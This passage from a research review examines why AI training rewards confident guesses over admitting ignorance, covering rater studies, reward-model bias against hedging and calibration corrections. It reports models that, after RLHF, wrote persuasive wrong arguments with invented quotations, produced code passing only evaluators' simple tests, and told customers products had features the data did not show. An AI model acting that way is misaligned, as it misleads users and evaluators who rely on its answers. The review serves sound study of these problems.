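where p_g is the share of good experts and p_e the share of answerable questions. Unless the official can check something afterwards, experts without an answer have every reason to invent one, so honesty breaks down.

Backus and Little compare two kinds of check. An answer check, which they call state validation, reveals whether the chemical is harmful. An answerability check, or difficulty validation, reveals whether a good expert could have known that. The table assumes the chemical is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The middle columns give the average reputation of an expert without an answer if all the other experts are honest.

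| Check | After "I don't know" | After a guess | Who admits ignorance in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 | Nobody |
| Answer check | 1/3 | At least 2/3 | Nobody |
| Answerability check | 1/2 if good, 1/4 if bad | 0 if good, 1/2 if bad | All good experts without an answer, and half the bad ones |
| Both | 1/2 if good, 1/4 if bad | 0 if good, 1/4 if bad | Everyone without an answer, but only just |

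### Why checking the answer is not enough

An answer check exposes wrong guesses, so it is surprising that it doesn't stop people from guessing. The reason is that a wrong guess shows only that the expert didn't know. Good experts with unanswerable questions don't know either, and they guess no better than bad ones. The official's belief after a wrong guess therefore falls to 1/3, the same as after "I don't know". Half of all guesses will turn out to be right and raise the belief to 1, which gives an average of 2/3. (Once everyone guesses, a right answer is less impressive and raises the belief only to 0.6, but guessing is still better than admitting ignorance.)

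An answerability check works because only good experts know what it will show. A good expert without an answer knows the check will show that the question is unanswerable, so saying "I don't know" is safe, while claiming an answer would expose the expert as a fraud. Bad experts have to guess. In the example, half of them bluff, hoping the question is answerable, and the other half say "I don't know", hoping it isn't. Of the 75 experts without an answer, 50 admit it.

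When evaluators can check whether a question was answerable, experts are fully honest only if the share of answerable questions, p_e, is no more than p_g/(1 + p_g), where p_g is the share of experts who are good. If half the experts are good, that limit is one-third. Above it, bluffing becomes safer for bad experts, and above two-thirds they always bluff, so anyone who says "I don't know" must be good.

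Answer checks help when experts care about the quality of the decision as well as their reputation. In an example from Backus and Little's *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (2020), experts are fully honest without any check only if they give the quality of the decision about 2.7 times as much weight as their reputation. An answer check lowers this ratio to about 1.3, and an answerability check lowers it to 1. With both checks, experts are honest even if they care only about reputation.

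### The assumptions behind the result

The failure of answer checks depends on Backus and Little's assumption that experts with identical incentives behave in the same way, and that the official's beliefs must be consistent with this. The official therefore can't conclude that every wrong guess comes from a bad expert, because good experts without an answer would have had the same reason to guess. If the official could treat a wrong guess as proof of incompetence, an answer check would sometimes be enough. It still wouldn't be enough in the example, where guessing would give an average belief of 1/2 that the expert is good, compared with 1/3 for "I don't know". But if 90% of experts were good, "I don't know" would leave that belief at about 0.82, and the threat of being judged incompetent could keep everyone honest.

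The restriction seems reasonable for an official who understands the incentives. It is less convincing as a description of real evaluators, who might well hold a confident mistake against an expert more than they would hold admitting ignorance.

Answerability checks depend on some questions being impossible for everyone. In their supplement, Backus and Little instead consider hard questions that good experts can sometimes answer. Claiming to know the answer to such a question no longer exposes a bluffer, and may even look impressive. In that case, an answerability check alone can't guarantee honesty, though combining it with an answer check may still work.

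The official cannot learn whether the chemical is harmful from the answerability check alone. If experts care only about reputation, those who know it is harmful and those who know it is safe have identical incentives, so the official cannot tell from their answers which is true. This problem is solved if the official can also check the answer or if the experts care slightly about the outcome.

### From reputation to reward

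Training makes an AI model's responses more likely when they score well, whatever anyone concludes about the model's competence. The model isn't protecting a reputation, which changes what Backus and Little's results imply for AI.

Their pessimism about answer checks mostly doesn't apply here. In their model, a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance leave the same impression, which amounts to setting the penalty L to 0. A developer can set L higher, and with an accurate answer key, a model that is unsure enough will then score better by declining. The result does apply to raters who give a wrong answer and an "I don't know" equally low marks because neither helped the user. Those raters will reward guessing even if they check every answer.

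When no one can check the answer, experts in the model are always tempted to claim knowledge, since an answer never looks worse than "I don't know". A lenient rater creates the same temptation for a trained AI, but a suspicious rater can teach it to decline questions it could have answered, as Yue and Vance's strict judge did.

Answerability checks are useful in training for a simpler reason than in the theory, one that requires no reasoning about reputation. In the rash case, a dermatologist who sees that the description fits both ringworm and Lyme disease can reward the model for declining, and penalise a confident diagnosis, without waiting for a lab result.

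However, it would be a mistake to base a model's reward on the official's reaction to answerable questions. If an expert says "I don't know" and the question turns out to be answerable, the official concludes that the expert is bad. Such a reward would penalize a model whenever it admitted not knowing something that someone else could have known, as Gu and colleagues' reward does.

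## Do people rate confident answers above "I don't know"?

They usually do, even when the confident answer is false. In the rash case, a rater might choose the ringworm diagnosis because it sounds right, without noticing that the description also fits Lyme disease. Or the rater might suspect that the diagnosis is a guess but choose it anyway, because "I can't tell from this information" gives the user nothing to act on.

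Giving raters the correct answer would keep them from believing wrong diagnoses, but they would still dislike responses that don't offer one. A dermatologist who gives "I can't tell" the lowest mark because it doesn't help the patient may do the same after seeing the lab result. Developers who hope to fix their ratings by hiring experts therefore need to know how much of the preference for confident answers comes from raters missing errors and how much comes from their dislike of non-answers.

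### Rating true answers, false answers and declines

Nahar and colleagues made the most direct comparison in an experiment with 599 people in February 2026. They used 36 general questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it and what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote true answers and believable false ones, each two short sentences long. For the question of whether American lawyers may lie for a client, the false answer was that they can sometimes bend the truth and may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

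Each participant got 18 responses from one of five versions of the system. One version never declined, two declined twice, and two declined four times. In each pair, only one version gave a reason for declining. Half of the remaining responses were true and half were false. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version of the system | True answers | False answers | Declines |
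|---|---|---|---|
| Never declined | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Declined twice, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Declined twice, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Declined four times, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Declined four times, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Satisfaction was about 2.5 points higher for a true answer than for a rare decline that gave no reason, and about 1.8 points higher for a false answer. If a true answer is worth 1 point and a decline 0, a false answer is worth about 0.7, whereas Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule deducts points for a wrong answer. A model trained on these ratings would do best to answer every question, whatever its chance of being right.

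### Did participants believe the false answers?

Participants could partly tell true answers from false ones. On a five-point accuracy scale, true answers averaged about 3.9 and false ones about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people preferred false answers to declines for reasons beyond mistaking them for true ones.

However, 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so it doesn't show that participants recognised the answers as false. Most may have been unsure, or about half may have believed the false answers while the rest rejected them. With such a split, the believers could have raised average satisfaction well above the score for declines, even if everyone who spotted an error would have preferred a decline. The experiment therefore doesn't fully show whether participants rated false answers higher because they missed the errors or because they disliked empty responses.

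Nahar and colleagues don't report how raters would score answers they knew to be true or false, but their results allow a rough estimate. Between false and true answers, satisfaction rose by slightly less than one point for each extra point of perceived accuracy. If that held across the whole scale, an answer that raters knew to be false would score about 1.0 and one they knew to be true about 4.8. A decline without a reason, at 1.23, would then score slightly higher than a false answer, but guessing would still earn a higher average rating whenever the model had more than about a 6% chance of being right. For a rare decline with a reason, the threshold would be about 22%.

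On these assumptions, informed raters would no longer reward an answer that was certain to be wrong, but they would still reward answers that were unlikely to be right. The thresholds are only illustrative, because the calculation extrapolates from group averages well beyond the range of people's ratings. A better test would tell raters which answers were false before they rated them.

The choice of questions may also have lowered the ratings for declining. All 36 questions had known answers, and most people would expect a chatbot to be able to answer one like whether tap water is safe to drink. The researchers left out obscure topics and rotated the declines across questions regardless of what either model knew, so participants could reasonably have thought the system was declining needlessly. They might have been more forgiving if it had declined to say when a small-town railway station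 opened, or to answer a question that nobody could answer.

### What a reason adds

When the system declined only twice, giving a reason substantially raised satisfaction with its declines, from 1.23 to 1.91, but the declines still scored more than a point below false answers. When it declined four times, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

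Nahar and colleagues suggest that giving a reason makes an occasional decline more acceptable but can't make up for repeated failures to answer. The reasons may also have started to sound like stock phrases, because the system had only two, and participants who saw four declines with reasons saw each one twice.

The researchers also made up the reasons and assigned them to questions without checking whether either model had found too little information or conflicting information. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they gave higher ratings to a rare decline that came with a made-up reason. A model trained on such ratings could learn to attach plausible reasons to its declines without getting any better at detecting when it lacks an answer.

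### Does declining make the other answers more credible?

Nahar and colleagues found that declining some questions did not make a system seem more trustworthy when it answered others. Participants rated the accuracy of its answers about the same whether it never declined, declined twice or declined four times. They also thought it was about equally confident in its answers in all three cases.

Participants in this experiment would have been wrong to give the system more credit for declining, because half of the answers it did give were false in every version. People might learn to trust a model that declined the questions it would have got wrong, but only if they saw that its remaining answers were usually right.

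The declines lowered participants' overall opinion of the system only a little, if at all. After the 18 responses, participants rated it on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the five versions scored about the same. But people who strongly prefer definite answers to ambiguity rated the version that never declined about 0.4 points higher than the others on a five-point scale. On average, participants were roughly neutral about the statement that they would rather get some answer from an AI than none.

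A developer who relied on ratings of individual responses, as RLHF usually does, could therefore conclude that declining is a serious fault, even though the same people's ratings of the whole system suggest that it hardly matters.

### Errors that firm wording hides

Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge the accuracy of every answer, which may have made them more careful than usual. In an older study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of 900 responses by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error. The responses were news summaries, product descriptions and explanations of how to do things.

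Refusing a reasonable request was associated with the largest drop in overall score, and factual errors with a much smaller one. Workers were instructed not to mark a refusal as an error if the request was unsafe or impossible. The result therefore covers refusals that workers already considered needless, and it is little evidence of how they would rate a justified abstention.

The low weight on factual errors doesn't prove that raters are indifferent to facts, since they may not have noticed the errors. Checking a fact can take several minutes of searching, and even the workers who were looking for errors found facts harder to judge than refusals. Their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

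Hosking and colleagues tested how wording affects this by having models write in different styles, including cautious and assertive ones. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked about 60 responses in each style themselves. The comparison below excludes refusals.

| Style | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors marked by the researchers | Largest share the crowd could have caught |
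|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | About 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | About 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | About 9% |

The last column is the crowd's rate divided by the researchers' rate. It is a rough upper limit, because some of the errors that crowd workers marked may not have been real. Crowd workers marked about three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many in the cautious ones.

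Under the earlier formula for raters who miss errors, with a penalty of L = 3, a rater has to catch more than 25% of errors before declining can ever score better than guessing. At the detection rates above, a model scored by these crowd workers would gain even from wild guesses if it wrote in an ordinary or assertive style. In a cautious style, it would gain from guessing only if it had a better than 56% chance of being right, so the raters would be strictest with the model that was most open about its uncertainty.

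This is the clearest evidence that people miss errors in confident text, because workers were marking errors, not saying which response they liked. Their overall impression still seems to have affected their judgement. When Hosking and colleagues paired responses with the wrong request, workers marked more factual errors in them, even though the request doesn't affect whether the facts are right.

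Assertive responses also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run either way, since good responses may seem more assertive. The styles also differed in content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe in its assertive style, but in its cautious style it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater could prefer the recipe for its content alone.

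### Hedging costs less than declining

If people dislike uncertainty itself, they should mark down hedged answers as well as declines. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this in four collections of preference data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. By that count, raters chose a hedged text about 47 times in 100, which is only slightly worse than chance. (A reward model trained on these collections penalised hedges much more clearly.)

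The raters showed no preference for emphatic certainty either. Phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements 9% more often than emphatic ones. One explanation is that a plain statement already sounds certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to difficult geography questions. The participants were willing to rely on the AI about 90% of the time, whether it sounded emphatic or simply stated the answer. The 2024 *Cognition* paper *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* suggests that first-person emphasis may even be counterproductive.

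Raters may have rejected hedged texts slightly more often because more of those texts were wrong, rather than because they disliked hedging. Zhou and colleagues also tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and found that 53% of the models' emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of their hedged ones. If the responses in the preference data followed a similar pattern, raters who recognised some of the wrong answers would reject hedged texts more often. One of the four collections is also labelled synthetic, so some of its choices may not have come from people.

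Declining seems to lower ratings much more. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a request and compare two models' responses. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest. Unlike many studies, this one separates safety refusals from "technical" refusals, in which a model declines because it lacks the information or ability.

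| Type of response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Attempted answer with a warning about the model's limits | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Safety refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Excluding ties, attempted answers with a warning won about 43% of the time and technical refusals about 26%. Users were therefore fairly tolerant of a model that admitted its limits, as long as it also tried to answer. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won only 13% of votes and safety refusals 4%.

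Technical refusals include more than abstentions. One of Pasch's examples is a sensible abstention, in which a model declines to give the current gold price because it has no live data. But the category also covers cases where a model can't do the task, and users have good reason to prefer a model that can. The percentages don't show how often the winning response was false. They also compare responses to different requests from different models, and weaker models may decline more often.

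Replacing the voters with AI judges might not help. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language models acting as judges rated safety refusals noticeably higher than people did, but not technical ones.

Studies of safety refusals address some of the problems with raw vote counts. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared conversations in which the same model received nearly identical requests but refused some and answered others. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset where the effect could be measured precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The requests were mostly risky, so these figures can't be applied to abstentions, but the same method could be. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to responses that gave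 part of what they had asked for. Including some useful content seems to make people react less badly to both safety refusals and abstentions.

### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

Research on human advisers supports the distinction between uncertain advice and no advice. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*) gave people advice about an uncertain event and asked them to make their own forecasts. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, put a number on the probability or said that one event was more likely than another.

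Most participants who had to choose between two advisers were inclined to choose the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. But participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". In follow-up studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between an adviser's numerical forecast and their own. In all but one of the studies, people were at least slightly more likely to use the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value.

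These results contradict the idea that people always want certainty, but they don't show that people welcome "I don't know". An adviser who puts the chance of rain at 60% helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella, while an AI that declines to answer gives the user nothing comparable. In the rash case, a response could explain why both ringworm and Lyme disease were possible and which symptoms would distinguish them. It would be just as honest about not having a diagnosis as "I can't tell from this information", and it might get much better ratings.

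The advisers were also predicting events that nobody could be sure about. People may be less patient with uncertainty when they believe a definite answer exists. A user who asks when a railway station opened knows it opened in a particular year, and may think an AI that answers "probably the 1880s" hasn't done its job.

### When wrong answers have a cost

People can value expressions of uncertainty when they lose something from a mistake and find out about it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI assistant named the capitals of little-known countries. Players could rely on its answer or decide to look the capital up later. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for deciding to look the capital up. Kalai and colleagues' rule has the same payoffs when L = 1.

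Half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In one version of the game, it sounded certain whenever it was right and hedged whenever it was wrong. Players learned the result after each of 50 rounds. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the certain answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. The hedges were useful because players could tell from them when not to risk a point.

In another version, the assistant sounded certain about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on those answers 73% of the time. They did become somewhat more suspicious, relying on 81% of all certain-sounding answers in those rounds, compared with 94% in the early rounds of the accurate version. But they also relied on more of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong. In the last 30 rounds, when the assistant's wording was accurate, they made the right choice only 86% of the time.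 Players whose assistant had instead hedged on five correct answers recovered to 98%.

Each version of the game had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying. Even so, players had a reason to avoid wrong answers and soon learned which answers were wrong, unlike participants in most rating tasks. Nahar and colleagues' participants received $2.94 for completing the study, whatever they thought of the false answers, and learned only at the end that some answers had been false.

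## How do these ratings shape what a model learns?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose 100 raters compare two responses to the user with the rash, "This is ringworm" and "This is probably ringworm", and 55 choose the first. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly mild preference against hedges in real preference data. A model trained on these votes in the usual way can still end up almost never saying "probably".

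### How 55 votes in 100 can remove nearly all hedges

The reward model first learns to predict the votes. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula introduced earlier, in which the predicted chance of a vote for the plain response, P, depends only on the gap between the two scores. Each vote for the plain response widens the gap by an amount proportional to 1 − P, and each vote for the hedged response narrows it by an amount proportional to P. With 55 votes for the plain response for every 45 for the hedged one, these changes cancel when 55(1 − P) = 45P. The reward model therefore settles at P = 0.55, a gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20 points.

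Up to this point the reward model has only reproduced the raters' split. The exaggeration comes when the developer trains the chatbot to score well. The plain response scores higher every time, so training keeps making it more likely, and only the penalty for drifting away from the original model holds this back. If β is the weight of that penalty, training that runs all the way to its optimum multiplies the odds of a plain response over a hedged one by

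e^(0.20/β) = (55/45)^(1/β)

For a model that originally hedged half the time, this gives:

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Share of responses hedged after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 2% |

With β = 1, the model hedges exactly as often as raters chose the hedge. Developers usually choose a much smaller β, because a heavy penalty would also keep the model from learning anything else from the ratings. Training tends to stop before the optimum, so the lower rows show limits that models usually don't reach.

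A penalty on hedging would be harmless if it applied only to correct answers. Suppose "probably ringworm" scored 0.2 points less than "ringworm" when the patient had ringworm, but 0.6 points more when the patient had Lyme disease. Hedging would then raise the model's expected score whenever it had less than a 75% chance of being right. But if the unhedged answer scores higher in both cases, hedging always lowers the score, even when the model is likely to be wrong. The effect of a real reward model therefore depends mostly on how it scores hedged answers that are wrong.

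### How reward models score hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, trained on the same four collections of preference data. They had it score possible opening words, such as "I think it's", for answers to questions about the capitals of various countries. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

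The gap of 5.89 between the scores for plain and hedged openings is far from how raters actually voted. It implies that they would choose the plain one about 997 times in 1,000. The mismatch may be partly because the reward model learned from full responses, which look very different from bare openings. The scores also come from a single model released in 2023.

Zhou and colleagues saw a matching pattern in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, where versions without RLHF hedged more often than they stressed their certainty, and versions with RLHF did the reverse. The versions also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

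Newer reward models penalise hedges even more consistently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model alongside four recent ones, including the leader on a standard ranking of reward models. They took complete answers to multiple-choice questions and began some with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible reward model would score a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. The middle column below shows how often each model gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column shows how many percentage points less often each model picked the correct answer when that answer was hedged, averaged over four sets of questions. The arrows show the effect of a correction explained below.

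| Reward model | Scored the hedged wrong answer higher | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 38% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3% → 83% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6% → 70% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28% → 80% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% → 47% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

Before the correction, the three Skywork models scored the unhedged version of a wrong answer higher at least 94% of the time. Training with them would give a chatbot almost no incentive to hedge an MMLU answer, even one that was sure to be wrong. The AllenAI model was less consistent, and on one set of general-knowledge questions it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

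The older model had less accuracy to lose because it was no better than chance on some of the questions, so its smaller loss is not a sign of quality.

To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues ran each reward model on the same answers with and without the hedge and averaged the difference in its internal activations. They then removed that component from the activations before the model calculated a score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the correction had little effect on the models' other judgments.

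It also made the reward model's treatment of hedges depend on whether its own answer was correct. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the answer it had picked above the hedged version 65% of the time on MMLU questions it got right, and 34% of the time on those it got wrong. This is roughly what a developer would want, but it is limited by the reward model's knowledge. Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores, and they tested hedged answers rather than outright declines.

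Some developers use a general-purpose AI model instead of a dedicated reward model to judge responses. They can give it a written rule for hedges, but a rule about wording doesn't help if the model can't tell whether the answer is wrong.

### Rewarding a high number

A model can also express its uncertainty as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour high confidence scores regardless of the answer. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, and added a random score, such as "Confidence: 8", to each response.

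Without these confidence lines, the reward model ArmoRM gave the better response a higher score in 92% of pairs. When the better response had a confidence of 0 to 3 and the worse one had a confidence of 7 to 10, the share fell to 41%. Leng and colleagues also compared two copies of the same worse response that differed only in the confidence number. The copy with high confidence scored higher 87% of the time.

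They tried two corrections. One gives the reward model further training on copies of each response with high and low confidence. It should learn to score high confidence above low on responses that raters chose, and low above high on responses that raters rejected. The training minimises

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the score and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. On another reward model, the correction had these effects:

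| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better response: copy with high confidence scored higher | 97% | 64% |
| Worse response: copy with high confidence scored higher | 94% | 38% |
| No confidence stated: better response scored higher | 83% | 82% |

The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the chatbot is training. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare response and compares that score, r, with a running average of recent scores, r_avg. The chatbot then receives

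r + 2(r − r_avg)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and a response scores 2, stating a confidence of 0.9 raises its reward to 2.8, and stating 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. For a response that scores 0, a confidence of 0.9 gives −0.8 and a confidence of 0.1 gives 0.8. The chatbot therefore gains by sounding sure of good responses and unsure of poor ones.

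Leng and colleagues trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Compared with ordinary RLHF, retraining the reward model lowered this error in 23 of 24 comparisons, and adjusting the scores lowered it in all 24. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3's error was 26 points after ordinary RLHF. The two corrections reduced it to 19 and 15 points, and accuracy rose slightly.

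Whether a model is less confident when it is wrong matters more for abstention. Leng and colleagues report this as a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same mathematics problems, the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.55 with the retrained reward model and to 0.56 with the adjusted scores. The models had mostly learned to state lower confidence whether they were right or wrong. Using that confidence to decide which questions a model should decline would work little better than choosing at random.

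The results also complicate the claim that RLHF itself makes models overconfident. Ordinary RLHF lowered Llama's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because it often made the model more accurate. But in that training, nothing prompted Llama to state its confidence. When Leng and colleagues added such prompts and kept the uncorrected reward model, the error rose in 9 of 12 comparisons. The bias seems to reach the chatbot mainly when training gives it a chance to collect the reward for a high number. (The other model, Mistral, showed smaller and less consistent changes.)

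Neither correction needs an answer key, which keeps costs down, but both depend on the raters' judgment. Retraining the reward model uses the raters' choice as a stand-in for the correct answer. If raters chose the ringworm diagnosis for a patient with Lyme disease, retraining would teach the reward model to favour "Confidence: 9" on that diagnosis.

### When training makes errors harder to catch

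Training could also make raters worse at catching errors, if the model learns to write more convincing wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge responses from before and after training.

In the reading task, Llama 2 7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with either a general reward model, built from Chatbot Arena votes, or one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They then hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

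In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually try a few simple tests, so the training rewarded DeepSeek-Coder 7B for passing each problem's two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
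| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more responses after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. The last column gives the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. For the general reward model, the share they caught therefore fell from about 53% to 30%. With a penalty of L = 3, and ignoring any correct answers that evaluators rejected, answering would beat declining once the chance of being right passed 16%, compared with 53% before training. A developer who collected a second round of ratings from the same people would therefore reward guesses that were much less likely to be right than those rewarded in the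 first round.

Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Training changed the responses. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set.

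### A flaw in the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for these experiments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and rated 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened ones. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

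Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer chatbot (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the chatbot and the reward model complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely moved in the original experiment. When they went back to giving the chatbot shortened passages and the reward model none, accuracy stayed near chance. In their rerun of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it didn't, so the missing text isn't the whole explanation.

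They had no human evaluators and didn't repeat the training with the task-specific reward model. The programming experiment had a milder version of the issue, since it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that cutting long texts is common in practice, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training has that effect.

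The flaw makes the reading experiment weaker evidence about RLHF in general, but more relevant to abstention. During training, the text usually didn't contain the answer, so the model couldn't find it and the reward model couldn't check it. The right response in those cases was to say so, but the model had to pick one of two options, and it learned to argue well for a guess. Both models were also small by current standards, and evaluators might have caught more errors if they'd had more than a few minutes.

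### When the model could have said it didn't know

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a setting in which the model could admit that it lacked the answer. In a simulated online shop, an AI assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as 5G support. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a table of product features. For the cheapest product, the researchers edited the table to list the feature as present, list it as absent, or leave the entry out.

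One study compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Another AI model classified what the assistant claimed about the feature.

| What the table showed | Claimed the product had it | Admitted not knowing | Claimed it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 88% → 98% | 9% → 1% | 4% → 1% |
| No entry | 21% → 85% | 62% → 10% | 17% → 6% |
| Lacks the feature | 12% → 68% | 26% → 6% | 62% → 26% |

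When the entry was missing, the assistant usually admitted before training that it didn't know, but after training it usually told the customer that the product had the feature. Because the three situations were equally common in the experiment, the table supported about 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. Customers therefore learned much less from a "yes" after training, but their satisfaction rose, with more than 80% of responses getting the top rating.

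The training doesn't seem to have confused the model about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options. These beliefs changed much less than its claims did. If those estimates are right, the model could still have recognised many of the cases where it should have admitted not knowing.

Vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some" became more common after training, while admissions of ignorance almost disappeared. A vague claim can suggest that the product has a feature without committing to it, so it may satisfy a customer when "the listing doesn't say" wouldn't. This effect differs from the penalty on "I'm not entirely sure" in reward models, and it makes counting hedges a poor way to tell whether a model has become more honest.

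The experiment used a small model from 2024, and the customer always wanted the same good news. Ratings collected after the customer had used the product might have been different. But the incentive is the same as in the rash case, where the rater wants a definite answer and can't see whether the model has grounds for one.

### From preferences to checkable rewards

Developers now also use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. There seem to be no public figures on how leading commercial models' training is split between these rewards and human preferences. Questions such as the one about the rash have no automatic check, so human preferences are likely to matter most for the questions that raters know least about.

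Rewarding answers that can be checked avoids relying on a rater who may not know the answer, but it can still favour guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that developers use for both testing and training, gives no credit for declining. Some researchers have added such credit, as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026).

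The problem can also return when a program can check only one of the possible answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) had small models inspect Python functions, half of which contained a bug. A model could call a function buggy and give an input that made it fail, which a program could confirm by running the function on that input. Or the model could call the function correct, which tests can't prove. The training therefore rewarded the answer "correct" without checking it.

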